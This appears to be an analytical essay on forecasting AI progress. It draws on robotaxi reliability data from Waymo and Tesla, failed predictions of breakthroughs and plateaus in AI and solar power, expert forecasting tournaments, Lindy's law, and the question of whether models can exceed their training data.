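Waymo had missed its target for Jaguars by a wide margin, but in 2026 it expanded to new cities faster than it had promised. At the start of the year it operated in five US cities and promised five more within the year. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) counted 13 metropolitan areas by 1 September, and *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) gave the total as 15 cities in November. In California alone, Waymo's cars completed about 51,000 rides a day in September.

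Tesla's taxi service began in Austin in 2025 with about 30 cars, each with an employee in the front passenger seat. According to Brooks, Tesla reported at least seven accidents by October. Musk wanted the service to reach six more metropolitan areas by the end of the year, but it reached none of them.

Waymo's safety record is good. The company reports that in more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer with serious injuries. It estimates that 841 injury crashes were avoided, which implies that about 185 happened, or one every 1.5 million miles. Outside evidence also shows Waymo doing better than human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of about 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles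 for Waymo and 4.06 for people. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, which found that Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than the average driver and 90% fewer than drivers of recent cars with modern safety features.

These figures show less than they seem to. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Fatal crashes are also too rare for a firm comparison. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the human rate at 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles, so we would expect human drivers to have only three or four in the distance Waymo has driven. Waymo's comparison with human drivers also covers only surface streets, which leaves out freeways, where its cars have repeatedly driven into road works.

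In June, Miller (2026) reported in *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones* that more than a dozen cars had entered these zones and that Waymo had paused its freeway service. The service resumed at the end of July. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, lists at least eight more incidents between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo then changed its software to keep cars away from closed lanes, but within days three more cars drove into lanes marked off with cones.

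California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that Waymo also restricted freeway driving in its other markets. The company then recalled its entire fleet, 4,488 vehicles according to Rivers' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). Waymo said the incidents involving closed freeway lanes caused no collisions or injuries, but it was still working on a remedy in late November (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). Federal investigators were also asking why Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses. Most of those violations came after Waymo issued an update to prevent them.

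### Was there a plateau?

If driverless cars had hit a ceiling in the 2010s, their performance should have stopped improving. No single score covers the whole period, but the closest is the distance Waymo's test cars in California drove between disengagements, when the car or the person behind the wheel ended automated driving. Waymo's filings with the state show this distance rising from about 1,200 miles in 2015 to about 30,000 in 2020. It doubled every 13 months on average, in the same years that the promises were failing.

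The distance then dropped to roughly 8,000 miles in 2021, and the Hacker News commenter gives about 10,000 for 2024. During this apparent plateau or decline, Waymo was moving its tests to the crowded streets of San Francisco and taking the drivers out of its cars. Companies choose where to test and have some freedom over which disengagements to report, so the figures are a poor guide to ability once the conditions change.

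For later years we can use the distance driven with nobody at the wheel. Waymo (2023) announced its first million miles early that year. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites safety studies at 7.1 million and 56.7 million miles. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) gives the total for September 2025, and Waymo (2026) gives the total for March 2026.

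| Data up to | Driverless miles (millions) | Fewer injury crashes than people | Fewer serious-injury crashes than people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 1 | | |
| Late 2023 | 7.1 | 80% | |
| Early 2025 | 56.7 | | 85% |
| September 2025 | 127 | | |
| December 2025 | 171 | 82% | 92% |
| March 2026 | over 220 | 82% | 94% |
| June 2026 | over 270 | 82% | 95% |

Waymo's total mileage doubled about every four and a half months between early 2023 and September 2025. Growth then slowed sharply. Waymo's cars drove about 44 million miles in the last quarter of 2025 and about 50 million in each of the next two. These differences are approximate because of rounding and changes in which cities Waymo includes. Growth in rides also slowed. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, and suggests that they might reach a million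 by early 2026. In California, rides had reached 357,000 a week by September 2026, 50% more than a year earlier.

These numbers measure use, so someone who fitted an S-curve to them could easily conclude that driverless cars had passed their inflection point even if their performance was still improving. Hubbard shows use and performance moving in opposite directions in the third quarter of 2026. Rides in California fell by 3% from the quarter before, while collisions fell from 291 to 201 even though the cars drove 18% further. The resulting rate of 6.0 collisions per million miles was the lowest in the seven quarters with comparable data. The freeway pause caused part of the fall in rides, and the cars drove nearly half their miles that quarter without a passenger.

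The column for injury crashes has barely moved since 2023, which is harder to explain away. One reason may be that Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault. Other people would still run into even a perfect driver, so the measure can't reach 100%. Serious-injury crashes did fall, from 15% of the human rate to 5%, but they are few and the comparison methods have changed, so we shouldn't read much into the exact figures. The rate at which cars needed remote help did not improve between the second and third quarters of 2026.

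On balance, the evidence fits a long climb better than a plateau. Anyone who had drawn a lesson from driverless cars at the start of 2024 would probably have wrongly expected a plateau. The Los Angeles Times article *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) observed that sceptics might have felt validated when the authorities ordered robotaxis off the streets, and quoted Brooks's warning that another AI winter might be "just around the corner". At that point, Waymo's cars had driven less than 3% of the distance they would cover by June 2026.

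### Ten doublings

Suppose a self-driving car makes a dangerous error once every 1,000 miles, and the public will accept one every million miles. The second figure is roughly in line with the record of human drivers, who have about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles. The car must become 1,000 times more reliable, which takes about ten doublings (2^10 = 1,024).

The next table shows this calculation for a typical 4.25-mile ride and for the 33.3 million miles that Waymo's cars drove in California in one quarter.

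| Doublings completed | Miles between errors | Chance of an error on one ride | Errors in California per quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.4% | 33,300 |
| 3 | 8,000 | 0.05% | 4,160 |
| 7 | 128,000 | 0.003% | 260 |
| 10 | 1,024,000 | 0.0004% | 33 |

A passenger would almost certainly have a faultless ride in any of these cars, even though a company running the first one would have about 360 dangerous errors a day. This is why demonstrations misled so many people. Andrej Karpathy, who led the development of Tesla's self-driving software from 2017 to 2022, rode in one of Google's cars in about 2014 and found it perfect. If the ride was 30 miles long, a car that errs once in 1,000 miles would complete it without an error 97% of the time, and a car that errs once in a million miles would nearly always do so. The likelihood ratio is only 1.03, so the ride gave Karpathy almost no evidence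 about which of the two he was in.

In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025, Karpathy called the work that remains after a good demonstration a "march of nines". He said that each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 90% to 99% or from 99% to 99.9%, takes about the same amount of work. He thought his team had got through two or three nines in five years. Each nine is a tenfold improvement, or 3.3 doublings, so this pace is one doubling every six to nine months. Ten doublings would take five to seven and a half years at that pace, and nearly eleven years at the 13 months per doubling in Waymo's filings.

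Steady exponential progress would therefore have produced roughly the delay that we saw. Forecasters mistakenly assumed that a car which drives 99.9% of miles without an error is 99.9% finished, when the distance it drives between errors still has to double ten times. Karpathy's rule is also quite encouraging because it includes no ceiling on progress. If each additional nine of reliability takes the same amount of work, constant effort produces exponential improvement.

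### What Brooks and Karpathy infer about AI

Brooks drew a much stronger conclusion from driverless cars. He argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, would have to be able to drive. So if Urmson was right that driverless cars needed another 30 to 50 years, AGI must be at least that far away.

A reader objected, quoting other interviews in which Urmson expected small deployments within about five years and then a gradual spread over 30 to 50 years. Brooks answered that the early services would be limited to certain places, and that cars able to drive on any road without help were still decades off. He was right about the limits, but Urmson's longer figure seems to have been about how fast the cars would spread, and a technology can work long before it is widely used.

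A bigger problem is that the argument applies only to AI that can do everything a person can. AI does not have to acquire abilities in the order we find natural, so an AI that finishes a year-long programming project might still drive very badly. The time horizon on software tasks reached about 40 hours in November 2026, the same month that California banned Waymo's cars for failing to keep out of closed lanes.

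Brooks is more persuasive on why driving took so long. He told another reader, who had offered him a ride in a Tesla, that "average case performance does not include edge case performance". Karpathy makes the same point about software. He thinks a good demonstration may be nearly enough for a casual project, but a single mistake in production code can expose the personal data of millions of people, so programmers also face a march of nines.

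Karpathy also said that self-driving hadn't taken a decade, because it still wasn't finished. He noted that Waymo had few cars, that they weren't yet economical, and that people still helped them remotely. Waymo's fleet has since roughly doubled, but it still uses remote staff.

### Where AI agents resemble cars

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. Headline time horizons assume a 50% success rate, which would be far too low for a car on public roads. If an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of work, a 40-hour horizon at 50% reliability shrinks to about 35 minutes at 99% and about three and a half minutes at 99.9%. Raising the 99.9% horizon to 40 hours would take 9.4 doublings, which is close to the improvement that self-driving cars had to make.

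Rare cases also tend to occur at the same time. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dead traffic lights. The cars could treat these as four-way stops, but they sometimes sent requests for a human to confirm. So many requests came in at once that the replies were late, and stopped cars blocked the streets. Brooks concluded that Waymo did not have enough people on duty. A company that runs thousands of copies of one AI model has the same weakness, because an unfamiliar situation can cause problems for all of them at once.

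Accountability for mistakes can also delay adoption. One accident and its aftermath led to Cruise's closure, and Waymo lost access to California's freeways over incidents in which it says nobody was hurt. A hospital or bank that lets an agent act alone could face similar consequences from a single failure, even if the agent performs well on average. In such work, we should expect a long wait between the first impressive demonstration and reliable use.

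### Where the comparison breaks down

Most software work can be retried after a failure, unlike a drive that ends in a collision. If an agent succeeds half the time and a program can check the result, seven independent attempts give a 99.2% chance of at least one success. Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's attempts at the same task are far from independent, so the benefit is smaller in practice.

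A person can also check an agent's work before anything depends on it. A programmer who reads the code and discards the bad half still saves time if reading is quicker than writing, whereas a taxi that takes a passenger only halfway is much less useful. Agents can therefore be useful at levels of reliability that would keep a car off the road, so their developers can earn money and gain experience while reliability is still improving.

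Even Waymo began operating before its cars were reliable enough to manage without human help. A car doesn't need to handle every case itself if it can tell when it is confused, stop safely and ask for help. An AI agent can do this more easily, because pausing usually causes no problems, whereas a stopped car can block a junction. But the agent has to notice that something is wrong, and Waymo's cars drove into the closed lanes without noticing.

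Software also improves and spreads faster. Waymo enters each city through closed-course trials and phased tests on public roads, and it must buy and maintain every car. A developer can test a new model on thousands of tasks overnight and release it everywhere at once. If reliability improves in step with the time horizon, which has recently doubled every 3.6 months, ten doublings would take three years for an AI agent.

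## Choosing the precedents: failed breakthroughs, failed plateaus and Lindy's law

Self-driving cars are a natural precedent for AI, but the lesson we draw from history depends heavily on which precedent we choose. In AI's early decades, famous scientists promised human-level machines that never arrived. Official forecasters spent decades predicting a levelling-off in solar power, which didn't happen. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. Any case belongs to many classes with different success rates, and no general rule determines which class to use.

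### Breakthroughs that did not come

In 1970 Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, as expecting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" within three to eight years. Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him, but he and his colleagues made other forecasts that were nearly as bold. The website Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) includes Herbert Simon's 1965 claim that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. In 1958 Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took 39 years, about four times as long as they predicted.

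Expert systems, which applied long lists of rules taken from human specialists, attracted similar hopes in the 1980s. Carlini writes that they "went nowhere", which is a little harsh, because companies used them profitably for narrow jobs such as configuring computer orders. But the rules became harder to maintain as they multiplied, and the systems did not lead to general intelligence.

These cases are a poor sample. The Archive lists only predictions that failed or remain open, so its failure rate can't show how often AI predictions fail. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) also counts successes, and finds that one of five settled predictions came true. But it tracks "the loudest public predictions about AI", and people who want attention have a reason to exaggerate.

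Surveys of researchers are less selective. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites earlier work that found forecasts tend to place human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead, but leaves open whether recent forecasts continue this habit. In a 2016 survey, the median date was 2061, or 45 years away. By 2023 it was 2047, or 24 years away. If researchers had simply kept predicting the same number of years ahead, the date would have moved seven years later, but it moved 14 years earlier. That looks like a response to evidence, even though the new forecast falls within the 15-to-25-year range.

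### Plateaus that did not come

The International Energy Agency (IEA) publishes projections for each source of energy in its annual *World Energy Outlook*. According to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018), the main scenario in the 2018 edition had yearly solar installations falling to 90 gigawatts (GW) by 2035. The world was installing about 100 GW a year in 2018. In 2025 it installed 664 GW, more than seven times the scenario's figure for 2035.

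The IEA repeated this error. *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes how each new edition raised the starting point to match the latest installations, then projected a flat line from there. A study of every edition from 1993 to 2022, reported by pv magazine, found that the IEA had largely been right about total energy demand but had greatly underestimated solar. The agency eventually raised its forecast for renewables as a whole, by 76% between 2020 and 2022, according to Carbon Brief's *IEA’s renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after ‘largest ever’ revision*. The IEA could argue that its scenarios show what current policies imply and are not forecasts, but many readers used them as forecasts.

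The plateau may now have come. The figures below for years up to 2025 are taken or derived from pv magazine's *Global solar additions reached 664 GW in 2025* (2026). The 2026 figure is a forecast by the research firm BloombergNEF, which counts installations somewhat differently.

| Year | Solar capacity added (GW) | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 244 | |
| 2023 | 452 | +85% |
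| 2024 | 595 | +32% |
| 2025 | 664 | +12% |
| 2026 (forecast) | 556 | -16% |

A fall in annual solar installations in 2026 would be the first in records going back to 2000, according to Energy Connects' *Global Solar Growth Set to Slow for First Time, BNEF Says* (2025). Most of BloombergNEF's latest forecast cut comes from China, where Joule Post's *Global Solar Forecast 2026 Cut to 556 GW as China Growth Craters* (2026) says developers must now compete in auctions instead of receiving fixed payments. SolarPower Europe's *Global Solar Market hits new record of 664 GW installation in 2025* (2026) forecasts that growth will resume in 2027.

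So someone who predicted a plateau every year would finally be right, but only after missing most of the growth. From 2022 to 2025 alone, the world added about 1,950 GW. It would have added about 400 GW if annual installations had stayed at their 2018 level.

Even now, fitting an S-curve to solar capacity would be rash. Total capacity was 2.96 terawatts (TW, or thousands of gigawatts) at the end of 2025, according to IEA PVPS's *Trends in PV Applications 2026* (2026). If yearly additions peaked then, at the curve's halfway point, the ceiling would be about 6 TW. But Touriño Jacobo (2026), in *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*, reports an IEA forecast that would take the total past that ceiling, to about 6.5 TW, by 2031. The forecast additions average 600 GW a year over six years, so the agency is again projecting a roughly flat line from the latest figures, though with better reasons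 this time.

The United Nations made a similar mistake about birth rates. Astral Codex Ten points out that in countries where birth rates were falling, successive UN projections showed the decline levelling off almost immediately, but it continued. South Korea's rate may have levelled off in 2025, while Chile's and Colombia's are still falling. The error came partly from the UN's choice of precedents. To estimate how low birth rates recover, its statisticians used only countries where a recovery had already begun.

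AI has its own failed plateaus. In the March 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that making neural networks larger would not give them reliable reasoning, and that developers should combine them with symbolic methods. GPT-4 came out a year later with a time horizon of about 4 minutes, and by November 2026 the best models had reached about 40 hours, 600 times as long. Marcus was right that models would keep making confident mistakes, but they didn't stop improving.

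### What a list of precedents can support

Some writers try to avoid picking examples by using the largest possible class of precedents. From the New World's *Research Progress in AI is Continuous and Slowly Diminishing* argues that every research field in history has reached diminishing returns. It concludes that the probability of AI improving itself at a runaway pace is "far less than 0.01%".

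The arithmetic doesn't justify a probability below 0.01%. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard estimate for an event that has never happened in n comparable trials, gives the event a probability of 1/(n + 2) on the next trial. To get below 0.01%, we would need about 10,000 independent research fields comparable to AI. With 100 fields, the estimate is about 1%. The fields are also not independent, since physics, chemistry and engineering all depended on the same universities, governments and human researchers.

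In both the failed breakthroughs and the failed plateaus, forecasters departed from the record. Minsky had no measured trend that reached general intelligence in 1978. The IEA had a measured trend but projected that it would stop. This is a reason for some distrust of anyone who predicts a leap or a halt without a specific cause. On that view, the early AI predictions are a good reason to doubt that a model with a 40-hour horizon will soon be able to do everything a person can, but a much weaker reason to doubt that the horizon will reach 80 hours.

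But we chose these examples knowing how they turned out, so they can't show that trends usually continue. We need studies in which researchers chose the cases before looking at the outcomes.

### Fourteen technologies and no standard curve

Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis ran such a study in *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (2005). They complained that the evidence for technological S-curves was scattered, and that some of it was circular because writers had defined a technology's maturity by the flattening they meant to explain. They collected performance records for 14 technologies in four markets: computer storage, display screens, desktop printers and data transfer.

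Performance typically rose in irregular steps rather than along a single S-curve, with long periods of no improvement followed by sharp jumps. An observer in one of the flat periods could have mistaken it for the top of an S-curve. Newer technologies also did not always overtake older ones as the textbooks described. Some rivals overtook each other more than once, and others never did.

In *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, Sood, James and colleagues (2012) turned this pattern into a forecasting model called Step And Wait, which estimates how long a technology will stay flat and how large the next jump will be. They tested it against eight alternatives, including Moore's law and several S-shaped curves, and it predicted better than the traditional methods.

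These results undermine confident predictions of either a plateau or continued exponential growth. If technologies normally improve in steps, a year without progress in AI would be weak evidence of a ceiling, and several years of smooth progress would not guarantee another. But Sood and Tellis followed individual technologies, such as inkjet printing. The best performance available from any technology can rise much more smoothly, because one often jumps while another is flat. AI's time horizon tracks this kind of combined performance, since the best model of 2026 works quite differently from the best model of 2019.

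### How experts' AI forecasts turned out

Forecasting tournaments avoid hindsight in another way, because the organisers fix the questions before anyone knows the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one in 2022 with 169 participants, some of them experts in the subjects and others superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys experts about AI.

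| Forecasters | Question | Median or average forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% chance | Happened in July 2025 |
| Experts, 2022 | The same | 8.6% chance | Happened in July 2025 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems | About 2054 | September 2026 |
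| LEAP experts, 2025 | AI helps solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027 | 10% chance | September 2026 |
| LEAP experts, 2025 | Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by 2030 | 75% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | Longest time horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May |

The table combines *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (Forecasting Research Institute), *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) and *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

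The participants who underestimated AI progress in 2022 overestimated progress in climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually captured. These opposite errors make it hard to apply one historical discount to every technology.

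The mathematics forecasts show how a reference class can mislead. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Many of the doubters pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. At a constant rate of one solution every 25 years, the chance of another is 9% by the end of 2027, 19% by the end of 2030 and 46% by the end of 2040. The experts' medians for 2027 and 2030 almost match these figures.

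The old rate was for human mathematicians. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that in September 2026, 10,000 AI agents directed by OpenAI's mathematicians solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns how fluids flow. Todd notes that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few who had predicted such progress, and that Marcus had called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

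Other groups of forecasters did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored the predictions that 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals, had made for the end of 2025. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. They were too high on a programming benchmark (88% against an actual 80.9%) and too low on a cybersecurity one (62% against 82%). Epoch AI suggests that the cybersecurity forecasts were too low partly because people went by how hard the benchmark seemed instead of extending the trend in scores. The forecasters' largest error was on revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annual rate of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

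Some forecasts overestimated the pace of AI progress. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025, described AI taking over AI research during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measured progress was about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised this to about 75%. Todd thinks company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and that what they expected in six months typically took six to eighteen. That is a much smaller error than in Musk's forecasts for driverless cars.

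Earlier results were also mixed. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed the 2016 survey, in which 352 researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, and judged their forecasts "just right" overall. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that participants in another tournament underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated other indicators, such as compute.

Recent experts have therefore tended to underestimate AI on benchmarks, but this is evidence more about the forecasters than about the curve. Most of the large misses come from mathematics and programming, and they share one cause, the speed-up in progress after 2024, so six such surprises are little more evidence than one. Todd admits placing several forecasts halfway between the old and new trends because it was unclear which would last. Forecasters also learn, so a group that predicted too little progress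 in 2025 could easily predict too much in 2027.

Murphy and colleagues reported that the average expert saw a 28% chance of a plateau, with AI staying close to its 2025 abilities until 2030. We should treat this figure with care because, as *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out, the question asked how panel members would vote in 2030 rather than what would happen.

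The 2022 tournament also included two mechanical forecasts, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual experts and superforecasters failed to beat either. Combining everyone's forecasts made them much more accurate, but the result still didn't clearly beat the extended trend. The institute warns that many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or rare events that didn't happen, which a mechanical rule can easily predict. Even so, extending the trend is a reasonable default for the next year or two. To judge how long we can rely on it, we need a rule about when trends end.

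### Deriving Lindy's law

Astral Codex Ten suggests using Lindy's law for trends whose causes we don't understand. The law holds that a process will continue, on average, for about as long as it has already lasted. AI has been improving quickly since about 2019, so the default forecast would be another seven years of fast improvement.

The reasoning comes from the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott's *Implications of the Copernican Principle for Our Future Prospects* (1993). Gott assumed we have no reason to think we are observing at a special moment. Let T be the trend's current age and L its unknown total lifetime. If we are observing at a random moment, the fraction of its life that has passed, T/L, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

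The trend lasts at least s more years if L is at least T + s, which is the same as saying that T/L is at most T/(T + s). Since every value of T/L from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the probability of this is simply

P(lasts at least s more years) = T / (T + s)

With T = 7 and s = 2, the probability is 7/9, or 78%, which leaves a 22% chance that the trend ends within two years. The probability is one half when s equals T, so the trend's median remaining life is seven years. Gott's 95% interval is wide, running from T/39 to 39T, or from nine weeks to 273 years for AI.

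Gott had tried the method on the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. He calculated a 50% chance that the Wall would stand for between 2⅔ and 24 more years, and it fell 20 years later. This result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence for the method because the interval was so wide.

"On average" has to mean the median here, because the mean is infinite. The mean is the sum of the probabilities of surviving to each future year. That sum is about 19 years over the next 100 years and about 35 over the next 1,000, and it grows without limit. Very long lifetimes are unlikely, but they are long enough to keep raising the mean.

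The formula describes a Pareto distribution, in which the chance of lasting s more years is T/(T + s) raised to some power. Gott's assumption makes that power 1. For the mean further life to be seven years, the power has to be 2. The median then falls to 2.9 years, and the chance that the trend ends within two years rises to 40%. The forecast therefore depends heavily on whether seven years is the mean or the median, and we have no data from which to estimate the power for AI.

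### When did the trend begin?

The start date is an even bigger problem. Astral Codex Ten concedes that 2019 is somewhat arbitrary, and another essay on the blog, *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, lists landmarks that would serve equally well. The last column below uses 20 months, which is how long the time horizon would take to grow from 40 hours to 2,000 at its recent pace.

| Starting point | Age (years) | Chance of ending within two years | Chance of lasting until year-long tasks |
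|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks, 1950s | 70 | 3% | 98% |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 11% | 90% |
| The transformer, the design behind language models, 2017 | 9 | 18% | 84% |
| Large-scale training, 2019 | 7 | 22% | 81% |
| Chatbots, 2022 | 4 | 33% | 70% |
| Reasoning models, 2024 | 2 | 50% | 54% |

Choosing a different starting point can move the answer from 3% to 50% without any new evidence about AI. This is the reference-class problem again, because each starting point defines a different trend.

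Astral Codex Ten also says to count from the last time the trend changed shape, which favours the bottom row. On METR's data, growth sped up in 2024, so by this standard the trend is two years old and has an even chance of changing by the end of 2028. Gott's formula gives only the probability that a trend ends, whatever replaces it, so that 50% includes the chance of another acceleration as well as the chance of a plateau.

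The formula also assumes that we observe a trend at a random moment, but people tend to ask about a trend once it has become impressive, which on a logistic curve may be about halfway up. Suppose people only ask during the second half of a trend's life. Then T/L lies between 0.5 and 1, the chance that a seven-year-old trend ends within two years doubles to 44%, and the trend can't last more than seven more years. If they only ask during the first half, it is certain to last at least seven more years. We don't know which assumption is closer to the truth for AI, and we can't work it out from the formula.

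A commenter on Astral Codex Ten's essay objected that trends are not static objects. A logistic curve slows gradually rather than ending on a particular night, as the Berlin Wall did, so we would have to choose a threshold for when the trend has ended. At AI's recent pace, growth would take almost a year to fall from 90% of its original rate to half, which is a long time when the question is whether the trend will last two years.

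Lindy's law is only for cases where we know nothing except how long something has lasted. It would give a 90-year-old woman an even chance of reaching 180, which we reject because we know how people age. Solar power had been growing for 18 years by 2018, so Lindy's law gave that growth about a 5% chance of stopping within a year. That was a much better default than the IEA's flat line. But by late 2026, a forecaster who knew about China's auctions had good reason to ignore how long the growth had lasted.

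Astral Codex Ten accepts this and uses the rule mainly to shift the burden of proof, arguing that people who predict AI will stop short of some level should either explain what will stop it or accept Lindy's law as the default. That is fair, but it applies equally to people who are sure AI will reach that level. The rule gives a 19% chance that the trend ends before AI can do year-long tasks if we count from 2019, and a 46% chance if we count from 2024. A much lower or higher estimate requires some knowledge of the process itself, such as what the models learn from and how much of it is left.

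## The training-data ceiling: can a model exceed what it learned from?

Language models start by learning to predict text that people wrote, and many people conclude that the models can never do better than its authors. If that were right, the practical-limits test would have found its cause. Human ability would be the ceiling, and today's best models would be close to it. But people make three different claims about such a ceiling:

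1. A model cannot be more skilled than the people who produced its data (the skill claim).
2. A model cannot produce anything new (the novelty claim).
3. A model gets worse when it trains on its own output, so it cannot make up for a shortage of human data by writing more (the collapse claim).

A theorem supports the skill claim. Suppose one chess player finds the best move 70% of the time and another finds it 50% of the time. A model that copies both equally often will find it 60% of the time, less often than the better player. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Transcendence* that if every expert contributes equally in every situation, a model that imitates the mixture perfectly earns the experts' average reward, so it can't beat the best of them.

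The argument for the novelty claim uses information theory, and the one for the collapse claim is based on what happens to rare items when you copy a copy.

### What the information theorem limits

The theorem is the data processing inequality. Let X be whatever the data describe, D the training data and Z the trained model. If the model learns about X only through D, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; D)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Processing can lose information about X but never add any. This limits what a model can work out about some facts. For example, it can't work out what a lost letter said if nothing in its data depends on the letter's contents.

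But the theorem assumes unlimited computing power. Suppose someone multiplies two 300-digit prime numbers and publishes only the product. In the theorem's terms, the product already contains the two primes, because an observer with that much power could recover them. Nobody can do this in practice, so anyone who found the primes would have learned something. Similarly, the rules of chess fit on a page and determine the best move in every position, so a complete list of best moves would contain no extra information, although it would make a player who had it unbeatable.

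Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose measuring how much structure a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. They call this quantity epiplexity, and computation alone can increase it. They point out that the standard measures imply that AlphaZero, a program that learned board games without any human games, learned almost nothing. Epiplexity avoids that conclusion, but it doesn't measure whether the structure will help with a particular task.

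Information about the data is also different from skill, so discarding some of it can improve a model. A model that retains every move in a million games, including the blunders, has more information about the players than one that retains only their good moves, but it plays worse.

Finally, the theorem applies only if the model gets no other information about X during training. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) uses this condition to distinguish synthetic data (data that a model generates) that can help from synthetic data that only repeats what the model had already learned. Running a program to see whether it works, or doing an experiment, adds evidence from outside the model. A proof checker is a less clear case, because the axioms already imply every theorem it will accept. It is useful because the model doesn't have to rely on its own reasoning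 to check a proof.

The information argument still supports one narrow claim, that a model can't know facts that neither its data nor its later observations determine. This doesn't limit how well a model can play chess, prove theorems or write programs.

### Averaging out mistakes

The theorem about imitation also has a gap, because a model does not have to choose each move as often as the players it learned from. Suppose that in some position 40% of players find the best move and 6% choose each of ten bad moves. A perfect imitator plays the best move 40% of the time, but a model that always plays the most common move gets it right every time, even though most of the players it learned from got it wrong.

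Developers use a setting called temperature to control how the model chooses its moves. At a temperature of 1, the model chooses moves in the proportions it learned. Near 0, it almost always chooses the most probable move, which works like a majority vote among the people in the data.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on chess. They trained small models to predict the next move in human games, drawing on about a billion games from the website Lichess and limiting each model to games by players rated up to a certain level. The training data did not include the rules, the board or the players' ratings. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500. By the usual rating formula, a player rated 1500 should score about 95% against one rated 1000.

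Most of the gain came from a few positions. Lowering the temperature raised the average chance of winning by about two percentage points per move, but by more than five in some positions, presumably those where weak players often blunder in different ways.

The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not beat them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these players' choices were less varied, so voting had less to correct. A vote also can't correct a mistake that most players make. The skill claim is therefore false as a general rule, but averaging raises the ceiling only slightly, to the level of a crowd whose individual errors cancel out. Zhang and colleagues warn that this is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

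### Self-play, search and checked answers

Other methods can go much further because they get their corrections from outside the human data. AlphaZero started with only the rules of the game and a neural network that chose moves more or less at random. In each position, the program looked ahead through many possible continuations, using the network's estimates to decide which ones to explore. The move it chose after this search was usually better than the network's first guess. The program played whole games against itself, then adjusted the network to predict both the moves the search had chosen and the eventual winner. The improved network made the next search better, and the process repeated.

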